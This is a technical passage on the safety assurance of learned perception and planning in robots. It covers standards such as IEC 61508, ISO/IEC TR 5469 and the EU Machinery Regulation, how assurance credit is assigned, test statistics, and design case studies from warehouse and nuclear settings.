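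The software standard DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A software, 69 for level B and 62 for level C. Two level B programs therefore have 138 objectives to meet, and a level A program with a level C partner has 133, compared with 71 for a single level A program. Counting objectives is a crude measure of effort, but it suggests that splitting a function between two programs adds work. In return, one development error no longer brings the aircraft down.

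### How far the assessors must stand from the developers

Part 1 of IEC 61508 also sets a minimum distance between the developers and the people who judge their evidence:

| Level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | A person who did not work on the design |
| SIL 2 | An independent person, or an independent department |
| SIL 3 | An independent department, or an independent organisation |
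| SIL 4 | An independent organisation |

At SIL 2 and SIL 3, the stricter option applies if the developers have little experience with similar designs, the design is complex, or the technology is new. All three usually hold for a trained network. A SIL 2 claim that credits a trained network should therefore be assessed by at least a separate department.

For an ASIL D function, ISO 26262 requires an assessor who is independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority. This requirement depends on the original ASIL, so a manufacturer cannot relax it by splitting ASIL D into two ASIL B elements. ISO 13849 is less strict, since Part 2 recommends that people independent of the design validate the safety functions, and they need not come from an outside body.

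### Usage levels and technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

The credit rules assume that engineers can develop each element with recognised methods. According to ISO/IEC, mature functional safety standards do not cover AI, and some forbid it. Their report TR 5469 therefore combines the usage levels, which describe where the AI is used, with three technology classes, which describe how well existing methods apply to it.

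In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI under existing standards, as with a simple linear rule whose parameters an engineer sets by hand. In Class II, existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify additional methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. In Class III, nobody knows of such methods. Parts of one detector can fall into different classes, because the code libraries that run a network may be Class I while the trained model is Class II or III.

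The examples and postures in this table are interpretations, since TR 5469 does not use the posture names:

| Usage level | Where the AI sits | Example on a warehouse robot | Nearest posture |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | A person detector that the argument relies on to stop the robot | Independently or diversely assured |
| A2 | In the safety-related system, without making decisions | A network that warns of dirt on the scanner | Assured only if the argument counts the warning |
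| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A learned tool that proposes the size of the protective field | None, because the tool is not in the control stream |
| B2 | Used only in development, for a function that does not decide | A learned tool that helps design a display | None |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A planner, or a detector that can only slow the robot | Unassured supplemental |
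| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it | A sandboxed network that counts parcels | Unassured supplemental |

A development tool at level B1 still deserves attention. If one tool proposes both the scanner's field and the radar's, its mistake reaches both.

Under the scheme, Class I technology can follow existing standards at every level. Class II technology must meet additional requirements at levels A1 to C. Class III technology can qualify only at level D, where existing standards are enough for any class. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation.

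The scheme is therefore stricter about unassured supplements than the deletion and worst-output tests. A Class III detector that can only slow the robot might pass both tests, yet it has no recognised route at level C. The designer could argue for level D, which requires segregation and control of the AI's behaviour. An arbiter that accepts only restrictions from the detector, and limits how many stops it can cause, provides some of that control. But an assessor could reply that the detector still changes how often the scanner has to act, which is ISO/IEC's example of level C.

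TR 5469 also covers architectures similar to runtime assurance. The monitor may use AI, but the designer then has to justify the claim that it is independent of the system it monitors. ISO/IEC recommend combining redundancy with diversity, such as different teams, labelling rules, training data, sensors and types of AI, but give no rule for how much credit a designer can claim for each difference.

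### Standards under revision

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it offers guidance and contains no requirements that a robot maker could certify against. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which is meant to follow it, was still in development in 2025. Wolny, Vock and colleagues (2025) describe it in *The need for systematic approaches in risk assessment of safety-critical AI-applications* as a successor written by the group that maintains IEC 61508.

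Wolny and colleagues also note that neither document uses safety cases, the structured, evidence-backed arguments that car standards require. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation*, write instead that TR 5469 makes such an argument mandatory. TR 5469 mentions an assurance case only as one way to present the overall argument, which supports Wolny and colleagues.

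The credit rule above comes from the second edition of IEC 61508, published in 2010. The committee was still drafting the third edition in 2025, so a safety argument that relies on the rule should name the edition.

In 2025, ISO published new editions of both parts of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots. They set requirements for individual safety functions and for classes of robot, replacing the previous edition's general requirement of PL d and single-fault tolerance. They also include the rules for robots that work alongside people, which used to be in a separate specification. ISO 10218 covers industrial arms and their work cells. The warehouse platform falls under ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, which requires PL d for detecting people in the robot's path.

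Neither standard suits a robot that falls over when it loses power. ISO's robotics committee is writing ISO 25785-1 for industrial mobile robots, legged or wheeled, that stay upright through active control. It was a working draft in 2025. Until such a standard exists, the maker of a humanoid has to use its own risk assessment to justify why a controlled fall, or a learned stop like the one Long and colleagues trained, is the safe response.

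### Third-party assessment under the EU Machinery Regulation

In the European Union, standards are one way to comply with the law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the older Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It sorts products into three groups:

- **Annex I, Part A.** A notified body, an outside organisation that a member state has authorised, must always assess the product.
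- **Annex I, Part B.** The manufacturer may assess the product itself, but only if it follows harmonised standards (or EU common specifications) that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
- **Everything else.** The manufacturer assesses the product itself.

A notified body can examine a sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's quality system or check each unit. The European Parliament lists six categories in Part A. The fifth is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" that ensure safety functions, and the sixth is machines with such systems built in. Part B includes logic units for safety functions and devices that detect people, whether or not they use learning.

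Some duties apply on every route. A fault in the hardware or control logic must not lead to a hazardous situation. Nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, and protective devices must stay fully effective or trigger a stop. These duties are close to the restrict-only rule, since a learned source that could cancel a stop would violate them. A self-evolving control system must also keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and retain records of its safety-related decisions for a year.

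### What counts as "self-evolving"

Locherer and colleagues point out that neither the Machinery Regulation nor the EU's AI Act defines the term. Wolny and colleagues, several of whom work for German federal agencies, read it narrowly, as covering only systems that continue to learn after sale. On that reading, a network whose parameters no longer change falls outside Part A.

In *Self evolving behaviour in machinery*, the testing company Intertek (2025) argues that the evolution happens during training and shows in operation, so most machine-learning components, including some with fixed parameters, will probably count as having self-evolving behaviour. Intertek has a commercial interest in this reading because testing companies earn money from assessments, but that does not make the argument wrong. Locherer and colleagues also read Part A as covering safety components that use machine learning.

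The wording favours the narrow reading, which excludes frozen networks. The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the "intended evolution" of the machine's behaviour during its life, and the rules on control systems refer to a learning phase of the machine itself. The purpose of Part A favours the broad reading, because its criteria include a lack of harmonised standards and uncertainty in risk assessment methods, both of which also apply to frozen networks.

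The narrow reading also leaves almost nothing in the category. In *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, Adelard considers it infeasible in most cases to assure a system that keeps learning, because its makers would have to show that every possible change is safe. TR 5469 also does not provide for such a system inside a safety function.

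A learned person detector sold as a separate safety component currently needs a notified body on either reading. On the broad reading it belongs in Part A, which requires one. On the narrow reading it belongs in Part B, where the manufacturer can avoid a notified body only by following harmonised standards. In August 2026, EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported that no harmonised standards for AI were yet available under the Regulation.

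The dispute matters more if a robot maker builds its own frozen detector into its robot and relies on it for safety. Under the broad reading, a notified body must assess that system. Under the narrow reading, the maker can probably assess the whole robot itself, because driverless trucks are not a listed category.

The Commission's guide to the Regulation may settle the question, though it will not be legally binding. The Commission published the first chapters in October 2026. According to IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, the official guide's editors had not yet agreed on the draft about AI-supported safety functions and were still finishing the notes on autonomous mobile machines.

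### The 2026 change to the AI Act

Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo third-party assessment. The Act's requirements, such as those on risk management, data quality, record keeping and human oversight, would have applied to machinery alongside the Machinery Regulation.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery into the section of the AI Act's list of product laws to which only a few of the Act's articles apply. As *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains, the Commission must now write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers may rely on those adopted under the AI Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that the amendment came at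 short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

The Machinery Regulation's starting date is still January 2027. From then until the detailed AI requirements apply, which could be about 18 months later, a learned safety component will have to meet the Regulation's general requirements but not the AI ones.

The new requirements will cover the systems that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, so the classification still matters. Wolny and colleagues, writing before the change, thought that a person detector could avoid this classification if a harmonised standard let the manufacturer do without a notified body. But under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026), the manufacturer's choice of assessment route does not alter the classification for products in either part of Annex I.

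The draft also treats a vision system that detects people in a robot cell and slows or stops the robot as a safety component if its purpose is to prevent injury. The manufacturer's instructions, technical documents and advertising determine that purpose. This creates a difficulty for unassured supplements, because a detector can be a safety component in law even when the designer claims no credit for it in the safety argument. Advertising it as protection for workers may be enough to make it one.

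A learned planner's purpose is to move goods, so it is a safety component only if its failure would endanger people. Under the draft, this depends on the system's architecture and failure modes. A designer with an independently assured stop function could argue that a planner failure does not endanger anyone. The draft does not discuss such backups, so it is unclear whether the argument would succeed.

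Retraining after sale may count as a substantial modification under the Machinery Regulation. A change qualifies if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it makes certain further protective measures necessary. Whoever makes such a change takes on the manufacturer's duties. A warehouse that retrained its planner but left the stop function unchanged would probably not be making a substantial modification, but one that retrained the detector responsible for stopping the robot might be.

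### Faults that the credit rules do not describe

The credit rules treat a systematic fault as a mistake in development that better methods would have prevented or found. Much of what goes wrong in a learned source is performance insufficiency, which may involve no mistake that anyone could correct. Adelard notes that AI applications generally lack a specification of expected behaviour, which makes hazards hard to analyse and limits what testing can achieve. Without a specification, engineers have little basis for assigning a systematic capability to a trained network, so they have no starting value for the one-level rule of IEC 61508.

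The size of the credit is also doubtful for learned pairs. One SIL step is a factor of ten in the failure rate, so a one-level gain makes sense only if the second element fails in no more than about one in ten of the first one's failures. This comparison is rough because systematic capability is not a rate. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, the figure for the average pair of student programs was 2%, which is within the limit. Cao and colleagues found that a camera detector missed 33% of the objects within 10 metres that a lidar detector missed, which is well above it. A complete stop function would need a figure less than a third as large to meet the limit.

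The main reply is that the rules do not require anyone to grade the learned part. ISO/IEC hold that machine learning does not change the principles of safe architecture, although it makes reliability and failure behaviour harder to define. When a requirement is split into ASIL D and QM, the monitor must meet the full requirement, and the evidence for it holds whatever kind of fault the network has. The rules also require independence. Two detectors that often miss the same people are not independent, so they get no extra credit when the rules are applied correctly.

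This reply is convincing for a learned planner behind a conventional stop function. It does not help when only the learned part can detect the danger, such as a worker crouching below the scanner's plane. The designer then needs credit for the network itself, which only a measured failure rate can support. ISO/IEC recommend deriving the size of the test set from the target rate and the desired confidence. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than one crouching worker in 1,000 takes about 3,000 independent, realistic encounters without a miss. The test must be repeated after every retraining.

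## Assigning postures to learned perception and planning

Engineers have to assign a learned source's posture separately for each hazard. When someone steps in front of the warehouse robot, the laser scanner can stop the robot without help from the person detector, so the detector can be an unassured supplement. When someone is lying on the floor below the scanner's plane, the detector may be the only source that can detect them in time, in which case it needs safety credit.

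### A procedure in six steps

1. Name the hazardous event, the safety function that prevents it and the level the function must reach, such as PL d. State which people it covers, for example those who stand, crouch, lie down, cross the robot's path or walk towards it.
2. List every source that can perform the function and every source that can defeat it. Include sources that only supply data, such as the robot's estimate of its own position.
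3. Apply the deletion test and the worst-output test to each learned source.
4. Search for causes that could defeat several of the remaining sources, such as one power supply or one wrong braking figure.
5. Assign a posture to each source. A learned source that passes both tests can be an unassured supplement. If it fails either, the designer has to add another source, restrict the robot or gather enough evidence to give the learned source credit.
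6. Write down which changes reopen the decision.

Step 1 sometimes makes the remaining steps unnecessary. Anderson (2022), in *Safety Cases for the use of Autonomous Systems in Nuclear Environments*, considers a robot that might hit the wall of a pond of spent nuclear fuel. Analysis might show that the collision energy, ½mv², is too small to damage the pond. A 20-kilogram robot moving at 0.5 metres per second carries 2.5 joules, about as much as a one-kilogram bag dropped from 25 centimetres. If the wall can withstand that, this hazard needs no safety function, so there are no postures to assign for it.

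### The warehouse robot and two people

Suppose an upright person steps out of a side aisle across the robot's path. The robot passes aisle ends at 1.0 metre per second, and its scanner can first detect a person there at 0.5 metres. If the brakes take 0.1 seconds to act, the empty robot needs 0.35 metres to stop. Fully loaded, it needs 0.5 metres, which leaves no margin. A limit of 0.9 metres per second reduces the loaded stopping distance to 0.41 metres.

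That limit works only if the robot's position estimate correctly shows when it is near an aisle end, so the estimate belongs on the list in step 2. In one of Negri's scenarios, somebody moves a stack of pallets and the estimate is then wrong by more than 0.2 metres and stays wrong. Starting the slowdown earlier would allow for small errors, but a robot with a large error could still pass an aisle end at full speed. The designer therefore needs evidence that the position estimate is reliable or has to apply the 0.9-metre limit everywhere.

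Suppose a person has collapsed and the scanner's plane, 25 centimetres above the floor, passes over the body. Without the detector, the bumper is the only remaining safeguard. With padding that compresses by 5 centimetres, a loaded robot can stop within that depth only if it is travelling at about 0.35 metres per second or less.

| Step | Upright person crosses the robot's path | Person lies below the scanner's plane |
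|---|---|---|
| 1. Function and level | Stop before contact, PL d | Stop before contact, PL d |
| 2. Sources that can perform it | Scanner with its field program, detector | Detector |
| 2. Sources that can defeat it | Planner (by driving too fast), position estimate, anything that delays the field program | Planner (by driving too fast), anything that delays the detector |
| 3. Detector deleted | The scanner still stops the robot | Only the bumper is left, and it acts on contact |
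| 3. Planner at its worst | Fixed code caps the speed at 0.9 metres per second | The robot arrives at 2 metres per second |
| 4. Shared causes | One braking figure behind the speed limit and the field, one computer | Glare or dark clothing defeats the only source that acts before contact |
| 5. Postures | Scanner and speed limit independently assured; detector and planner unassured supplements | No acceptable assignment at 2 metres per second |
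| 6. What reopens the decision | New loads, shelf layouts, speeds or field sizes | The same, and retraining if the detector has credit |

The designer has four ways to fill the gap in the right-hand column. The first is to add a sensor that covers the floor, such as the certified ultrasonic sensor described earlier, if the maker's evidence includes people lying down. The detector then becomes a supplement again. The second is to drive at 0.35 metres per second, which makes a 100-metre trip take almost five minutes instead of 50 seconds. The third is to fence people out of the robot's aisles, in which case the safety case depends on the gates. If none of these is acceptable, the fourth is to give the detector credit in the safety case.

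### Why perception is harder to back up than planning

A short program can check a planned motion from the robot's speed, its braking rate and the distance to the nearest obstacle, regardless of why the planner chose it. A detector's output is a claim about the world, such as "nobody is in the aisle", which can't be verified from the claim alone. Checking it requires observing the aisle again with a system that does not share the detector's blind spots.

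*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026), a thesis on verifiable robots, states that formal reasoning can establish properties within a model, but experiments have to show how well the model matches the robot's surroundings. Policy@Manchester (2022), a university policy blog, suggests that strong mathematical analysis may not be possible for low-level decisions such as image classification.

Perception also lacks a specification to check against. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues at a Fraunhofer institute work on a detector that stops a robot arm when a person comes near. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (2026), they call it a paradox that machine learning is most useful where nobody can write an exact specification, for example of what a human looks like. The training images then have to serve as the specification, so anything missing from them is also missing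 from the requirements.

The contrast has limits, since a geometric check can fail when its measurements are wrong. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Its perception system misread the situation, and its planner pulled over when the car should have stayed still. A geometric check that relied on the same perception could have approved the manoeuvre. Some bad plans can also pass a geometric check because their paths are clear. For example, a kitchen robot may turn on a stove nobody asked it to touch without hitting anything.

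Perception is easier to back up when the backup does not have to recognise people. The scanner stops the robot for a person, a box or a wall, and a false stop for a box only wastes time. This approach fails when the robot has to work close to objects that would trigger the scanner. NVIDIA's forklift keeps stopping for the trailer walls. Kurzidem and colleagues want their arm to stop for people but carry on when a driverless vehicle passes. In both designs, learned perception is valuable because it can identify when the robot need not stop, and the designer has to give it credit for that function.

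Kurzidem and colleagues have a partial backup, a conventional program that detects motion in the images. It can catch a worker whom the network misses because the worker is bending to tie a shoe. It would probably not catch a person lying unconscious, because that person does not move. It also would not transfer easily to the warehouse robot, because Kurzidem and colleagues' cameras hang from the ceiling, whereas almost everything moves in the view from a moving robot.

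### What credit costs if testing is the only evidence

The 3/n rule comes from the probability that a source with a constant dangerous failure rate λ runs for n hours without a dangerous failure, e^(−λn). To show with 95% confidence that λ is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit of PL d, testers need enough hours that a source at the limit would have only a 5% chance of having no dangerous failure. This requires n = ln 20 ÷ 10⁻⁶, or about 3 million failure-free hours.

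One robot running day and night would need about 340 years to collect the required hours, and a hundred robots would need 3.4 years. A single dangerous failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 million hours. All the hours must also come from one version of the network. If the maker retrained it every three months, the hundred robots would collect about 219,000 hours per version, enough to support only a claim that the dangerous failure rate is below about 14 times the limit.

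A miss rate per image is not a rate of dangerous failures per hour. Kurzidem and colleagues tested a person detector with a target of PL b, fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. It missed 1,897 of 7,532 labelled people (25%) on a deliberately hard test set, where many people were partly hidden or fully covered by clothing. If misses in successive images were independent, the detector would miss the same person in nine consecutive images only about four times in a million.

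They point out that this works only if the images are independent and the detector has no systematic weaknesses, but their own examples show such weaknesses. If one worker in 1,000 wears something that hides them from the detector in every image, the chance of missing a person is at least one in 1,000 however many images the robot takes. The four-in-a-million figure is also a chance per encounter, so it equals an hourly rate only if one person an hour approaches the arm. With one person a minute, the rate would be about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 24 times the limit for PL b.

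A function that is rarely needed requires less evidence. IEC 61508 grades functions with no more than one demand a year by their chance of failing on each demand, and SIL 2 then means fewer than one failure in 100 demands. Detecting the person in all of about 300 independent encounters with people lying on the floor would support that figure with 95% confidence. The encounters would have to differ in person, clothing, pose, floor and lighting, because 300 images of one mannequin are little better than a single test. ISO 13849 has no per-demand scale, so a designer would have to make this argument under IEC 61508.

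Pairing the detector with a verified component that may be perfect would lower the reliability required of the detector. No such component covers the person on the floor, because the scanner cannot detect them.

### What learning assurance adds

Test results do not show whether the test set resembles the warehouse. Learning assurance addresses this by requiring developers to justify each step from the hazard to the network running on the robot. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) sets out AMLAS, a six-stage method developed at the University of York. The paper illustrates the method with a car's road-sign detector, and the last column of the table applies it to the warehouse robot.

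| Stage | What the developers justify | For a person lying on the floor |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component's role, its surroundings and the hazards it affects | The detector must stop the robot for people below the scanner's plane |
| 2. Requirements | The translation of the system's requirement into one for the model | Find the person at 1.8 metres or more, the loaded robot's stopping distance with its delay |
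| 3. Data | The data for training, validating and testing | Images of people lying at all angles, partly behind shelves, in poor light |
| 4. Learning | The way the developers created the model from the data | A training method that penalises a miss more than a false stop |
| 5. Verification | Performance on inputs that were not in the training data | Tests with other people in another warehouse |
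| 6. Deployment | Whether the model still meets the requirement inside the system | Tests on the robot's own camera and computer, while it drives |

The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the detector misses people under blankets, the developers go back to stage 2 to widen the requirement and to stage 3 to collect more images. The process produces a structured argument with its evidence attached, which an assessor can challenge at any point.

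Paterson and colleagues stress that safety claims hold only for the system, role and surroundings for which developers made them. The assurance of a detector for fixed ceiling cameras therefore does not apply when the detector is used on a robot whose camera is half a metre above the floor.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, describes a similar cycle. Kurzidem and colleagues borrowed it because they found that machinery standards give no method for developing learned safety functions. They began by defining the operating conditions, including how fast people move (at most 1.6 metres per second when walking and 2.0 for movements of the arms and legs). They then collected data, chose algorithms, measured errors and looked for remedies. They would repeat the cycle until they had enough evidence.

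The misses they found fell into a few groups that needed different remedies. They used three cameras at different angles for people hidden behind boxes, and added the motion detector for unusual poses. They suggest more varied training images for unfamiliar clothing, such as a fire-protection suit. If no remedy is enough, the developers have to renegotiate the requirement, for example by making the arm slower.

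This kind of work reduces systematic faults, much as disciplined development does for ordinary code. It does not produce a failure rate, and neither AMLAS nor ISO/PAS 8800 assigns a SIL or PL to a completed cycle. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that there is still no clear, straightforward way to achieve a safe system with AI, only many small steps. AMLAS is designed mainly for networks trained offline on labelled examples, so it does not directly cover a planner built on a large language model.

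Aviation is moving in the same direction. According to Grosvenor and colleagues, guidance from European and American regulators and an unfinished joint industry standard both place learned components in a development process with independent verification.

A detector with a thorough learning-assurance case may still not be an independent backup for the scanner, for example if its developers used the scanner's readings to label the training images.

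### Designs that give learned perception no credit

The trial nuclear safety case quoted earlier, *The SIS, of which the SIF is part, is adequately safe*, covers a hypothetical robot that floats on a storage pond more than 10 metres deep and surveys the spent fuel, using an image classifier to navigate. The safety case includes no claim for the classifier. *Autonomous Systems' Safety Cases for use in UK Nuclear Environments* (Anderson and Dennis, 2023) explains how the robot would avoid collisions without one.

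Their simpler method surrounds the robot with whiskers that work like the warehouse robot's bumper and cut power to the propellers on contact. The whiskers pass the deletion test because nothing in the chain uses the classifier. However, the robot can only stop, when steering away might be better. Frequent contact would also wear out the parts and tempt operators to disable them, so Anderson and Dennis still want a minimal claim about how rarely the whiskers have to act.

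Their more ambitious method adds a second sensor, such as ultrasound or lidar, developed to a conventional safety standard. Either the sensor or the classifier can trigger avoidance, and a controller built from explicit rules chooses the manoeuvre. Engineers can use a model checker to prove that the rules respond correctly, which lets them claim assurance credit for the decision-making without claiming any for the classifier.

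Letting the classifier trigger a manoeuvre is riskier than letting it trigger a stop, because a manoeuvre introduces new motion and a false detection could steer the robot towards a wall. The safety case addresses this risk by letting the collision sensor, together with a timer, override the classifier. This protection depends on the sensor covering every direction in which the rules can steer the robot.

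Anderson and Dennis are reasonably certain that the whiskers would be usable now. The tools needed for the rule-based method are not yet mature. The software that can check the rules is academic, and Anderson and Dennis know of no checker that verifies both the actual program and its time limits. Anderson also advises against justifying an off-the-shelf robot from its service record, which in general never gives enough confidence. A simple guard around the robot is easier to justify.

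NVIDIA's *Safety Core Guide* describes a preview warehouse application that uses the same posture. Cameras on the building track the distance between a worker and a humanoid robot, and the system commands the robot to slow down when the distance is below 2 metres and to stop when it is below 1 metre. If the robot keeps its own protection at all times, these cameras can only restrict it, although a humanoid that falls over when it stops needs the separate analysis described earlier.

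A patent application by NVIDIA engineers Nilsson, Cox and colleagues applies the restrict-only rule to sensor fusion in general. The proposed system uses learned fusion when it is more conservative than rule-based fusion, and rule-based fusion otherwise.

### Designs that depend on learned perception

The trailer-loading cameras in the same NVIDIA software need credit because they fail the worst-output test. According to NVIDIA's *Integration Guide*, the system mutes the forklift's own safety sensors when the forklift is in the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the trailer or the restricted area.

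The decision logic can run on a separate part of the chip that NVIDIA describes as SIL 3 capable. This protects the logic from hardware faults, but it can act only on people whom the cameras report. The surrounding software adds several cases that the safety argument has to cover:

- The forklift's receiver checks for regular messages that show the link is alive. With the default setting and the timings in NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide*, it reports a fault about 55 seconds after the last message. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 87 metres in that time, so the forklift would need a faster way to restore its protection.
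- A preview monitor checks the health of the perception software. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, when it reports a problem, the decision logic records incoming events but does not act on them, and no safe state follows. If this happened while the sensors were muted, the system could ignore a worker's arrival. NVIDIA has not validated this behaviour for safety use, and integrators can leave the monitor out.
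- If several forklifts enter the monitored area, the system may not reliably match a command to the right one, as NVIDIA's *Known Limitations* warns. A mute command could then reach a forklift that is working among people.

A conventional light barrier across the dock entrance could take over part of the task. It would detect a worker who walked in, but not one already inside when the forklift arrived.

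*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives learned perception a larger role. Two matching low-cost computers each run a person detector and can stop a robot arm. Each has its own memory, watchdog and power domain, and they monitor each other. The design aims for PL d with Category 3, the ISO 13849 structure in which no single fault disables the safety function.

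In tests, the time from image to safety signal averaged 35 to 40 milliseconds and never exceeded 58. When Huang and colleagues injected faults, the system detected a stalled neural processor in 2 milliseconds and a drop in supply voltage in 38 milliseconds. It took about 2 seconds to detect a failed sensor, because the threshold filters out brief glitches. Restarting a computer took up to 40 seconds, during which the other continued monitoring.

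All of this evidence concerns breakdowns and delays. The experiments did not measure how often the detector misses a person, which matters more for PL d. Because the design is symmetric, if one computer misses a person because of an unusual pose, the other is likely to miss them too. Under the procedure, the pair of computers guards against random hardware failures, but this evidence does not support the credit the detector needs.

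The two computers also share a formula. During design, a language model read ISO 13849 and helped to turn it into a rule, which engineers verify and fixed code applies. The rule requires the distance to a person to be at least

v × T + 1.5 × b

where v is the highest relative speed, T the signal delay and b the robot's braking distance. The extra half of b is the only allowance for how far a person walks while the robot brakes. On the warehouse robot, b is 1.0 metre and braking takes one second, so the allowance is 0.5 metres. A person walking towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second would meet it while it was still moving at about 1 metre per second.

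The warehouse robot's 1.2-metre field has the same gap. It protects people who stand in the robot's path or cross it, but not people who walk towards the robot, which is why step 1 includes checking which movements the function covers. A second computer using the same formula would not detect the mistake.

Negri's analysis at Amazon Robotics shows how to find sources and shared causes that a list of components leaves out. It uses STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a method that grew out of Leveson's work on accidents. The analyst starts with a loss, such as an injured worker, and names the hazards that lead to it. The analyst then asks how each command could contribute by being absent, wrong, badly timed or applied for too long. For each unsafe command, the analyst writes one or more causal scenarios and derives a requirement from each.

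In one scenario, a worker is injured because a stop command arrives too late from a system designed for 20 robots but used by 50. The delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds although no part has failed. A robot whose field allows for 100 milliseconds would overrun it by 16 centimetres at full speed. In another scenario, 15 people and eight robots in one area increase the total delay to 116 milliseconds, with every component within its specification. Engineers who checked the parts one by one would find nothing wrong in either case.

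Negri proposes a supervisor that monitors the learned perception for unfamiliar inputs, gradual drift and failing sensors, and slows the robot in response. It must slow the robot to 0.5 metres per second within 2 seconds, and a robot at full speed could travel almost 4 metres in that time. The supervisor addresses six of the eight requirements. The original robot must still meet the other two, which are to stop promptly and to detect at least 98% of hazards, so the supervisor does little about a person whom the detector misses under ordinary conditions. The design therefore needs either an independent stop function or credit for the detector.

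The planned trials would not provide that credit by themselves. Ten robots running for 30 days give at most 7,200 hours, and the later trial of 120 robots over six months gives about 526,000. Even with no dangerous failures, the larger trial would only support a claim that the dangerous failure rate is below 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, nearly six times the limit of PL d. Because it would test the whole robot, a record without dangerous failures would also be weak evidence about the detector alone, as with the Therac-20.

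### What outside bodies have certified

| Design | Certified or inspected | Proposed or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear pond robot (Anderson and Dennis) | Nothing; the nuclear regulator and a site operator commented on the safety case | The robot is hypothetical, and parts of the case are placeholders |
| Trailer loading (NVIDIA) | Halos Core, the operating software, certified to automotive standards; the safety concept inspected by TÜV Rheinland | Certification of each finished installation |
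| Dual-computer arm (Huang and colleagues) | Nothing | A path towards Category 3 and PL d |
| Supervised mobile robot (Negri) | Nothing reported | Simulation under way in March 2026, with both trials still to be scheduled |

NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* describes trailer loading as a safety concept that TÜV Rheinland has inspected. Inspection of a concept is an earlier stage than certification of a working system. A company that builds on the concept can have NVIDIA's accredited laboratory inspect the integration, but still needs a separate body to certify the final system.

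The software is also still changing. Version 1.3 is an early-access release that replaces the previous version's perception software, and some of its features are not meant for production. In the humanoid application, the cameras can only slow or stop the robot, so such an update calls for a check that this restriction still holds. For the forklift, how often the cameras miss a person has to be reassessed.
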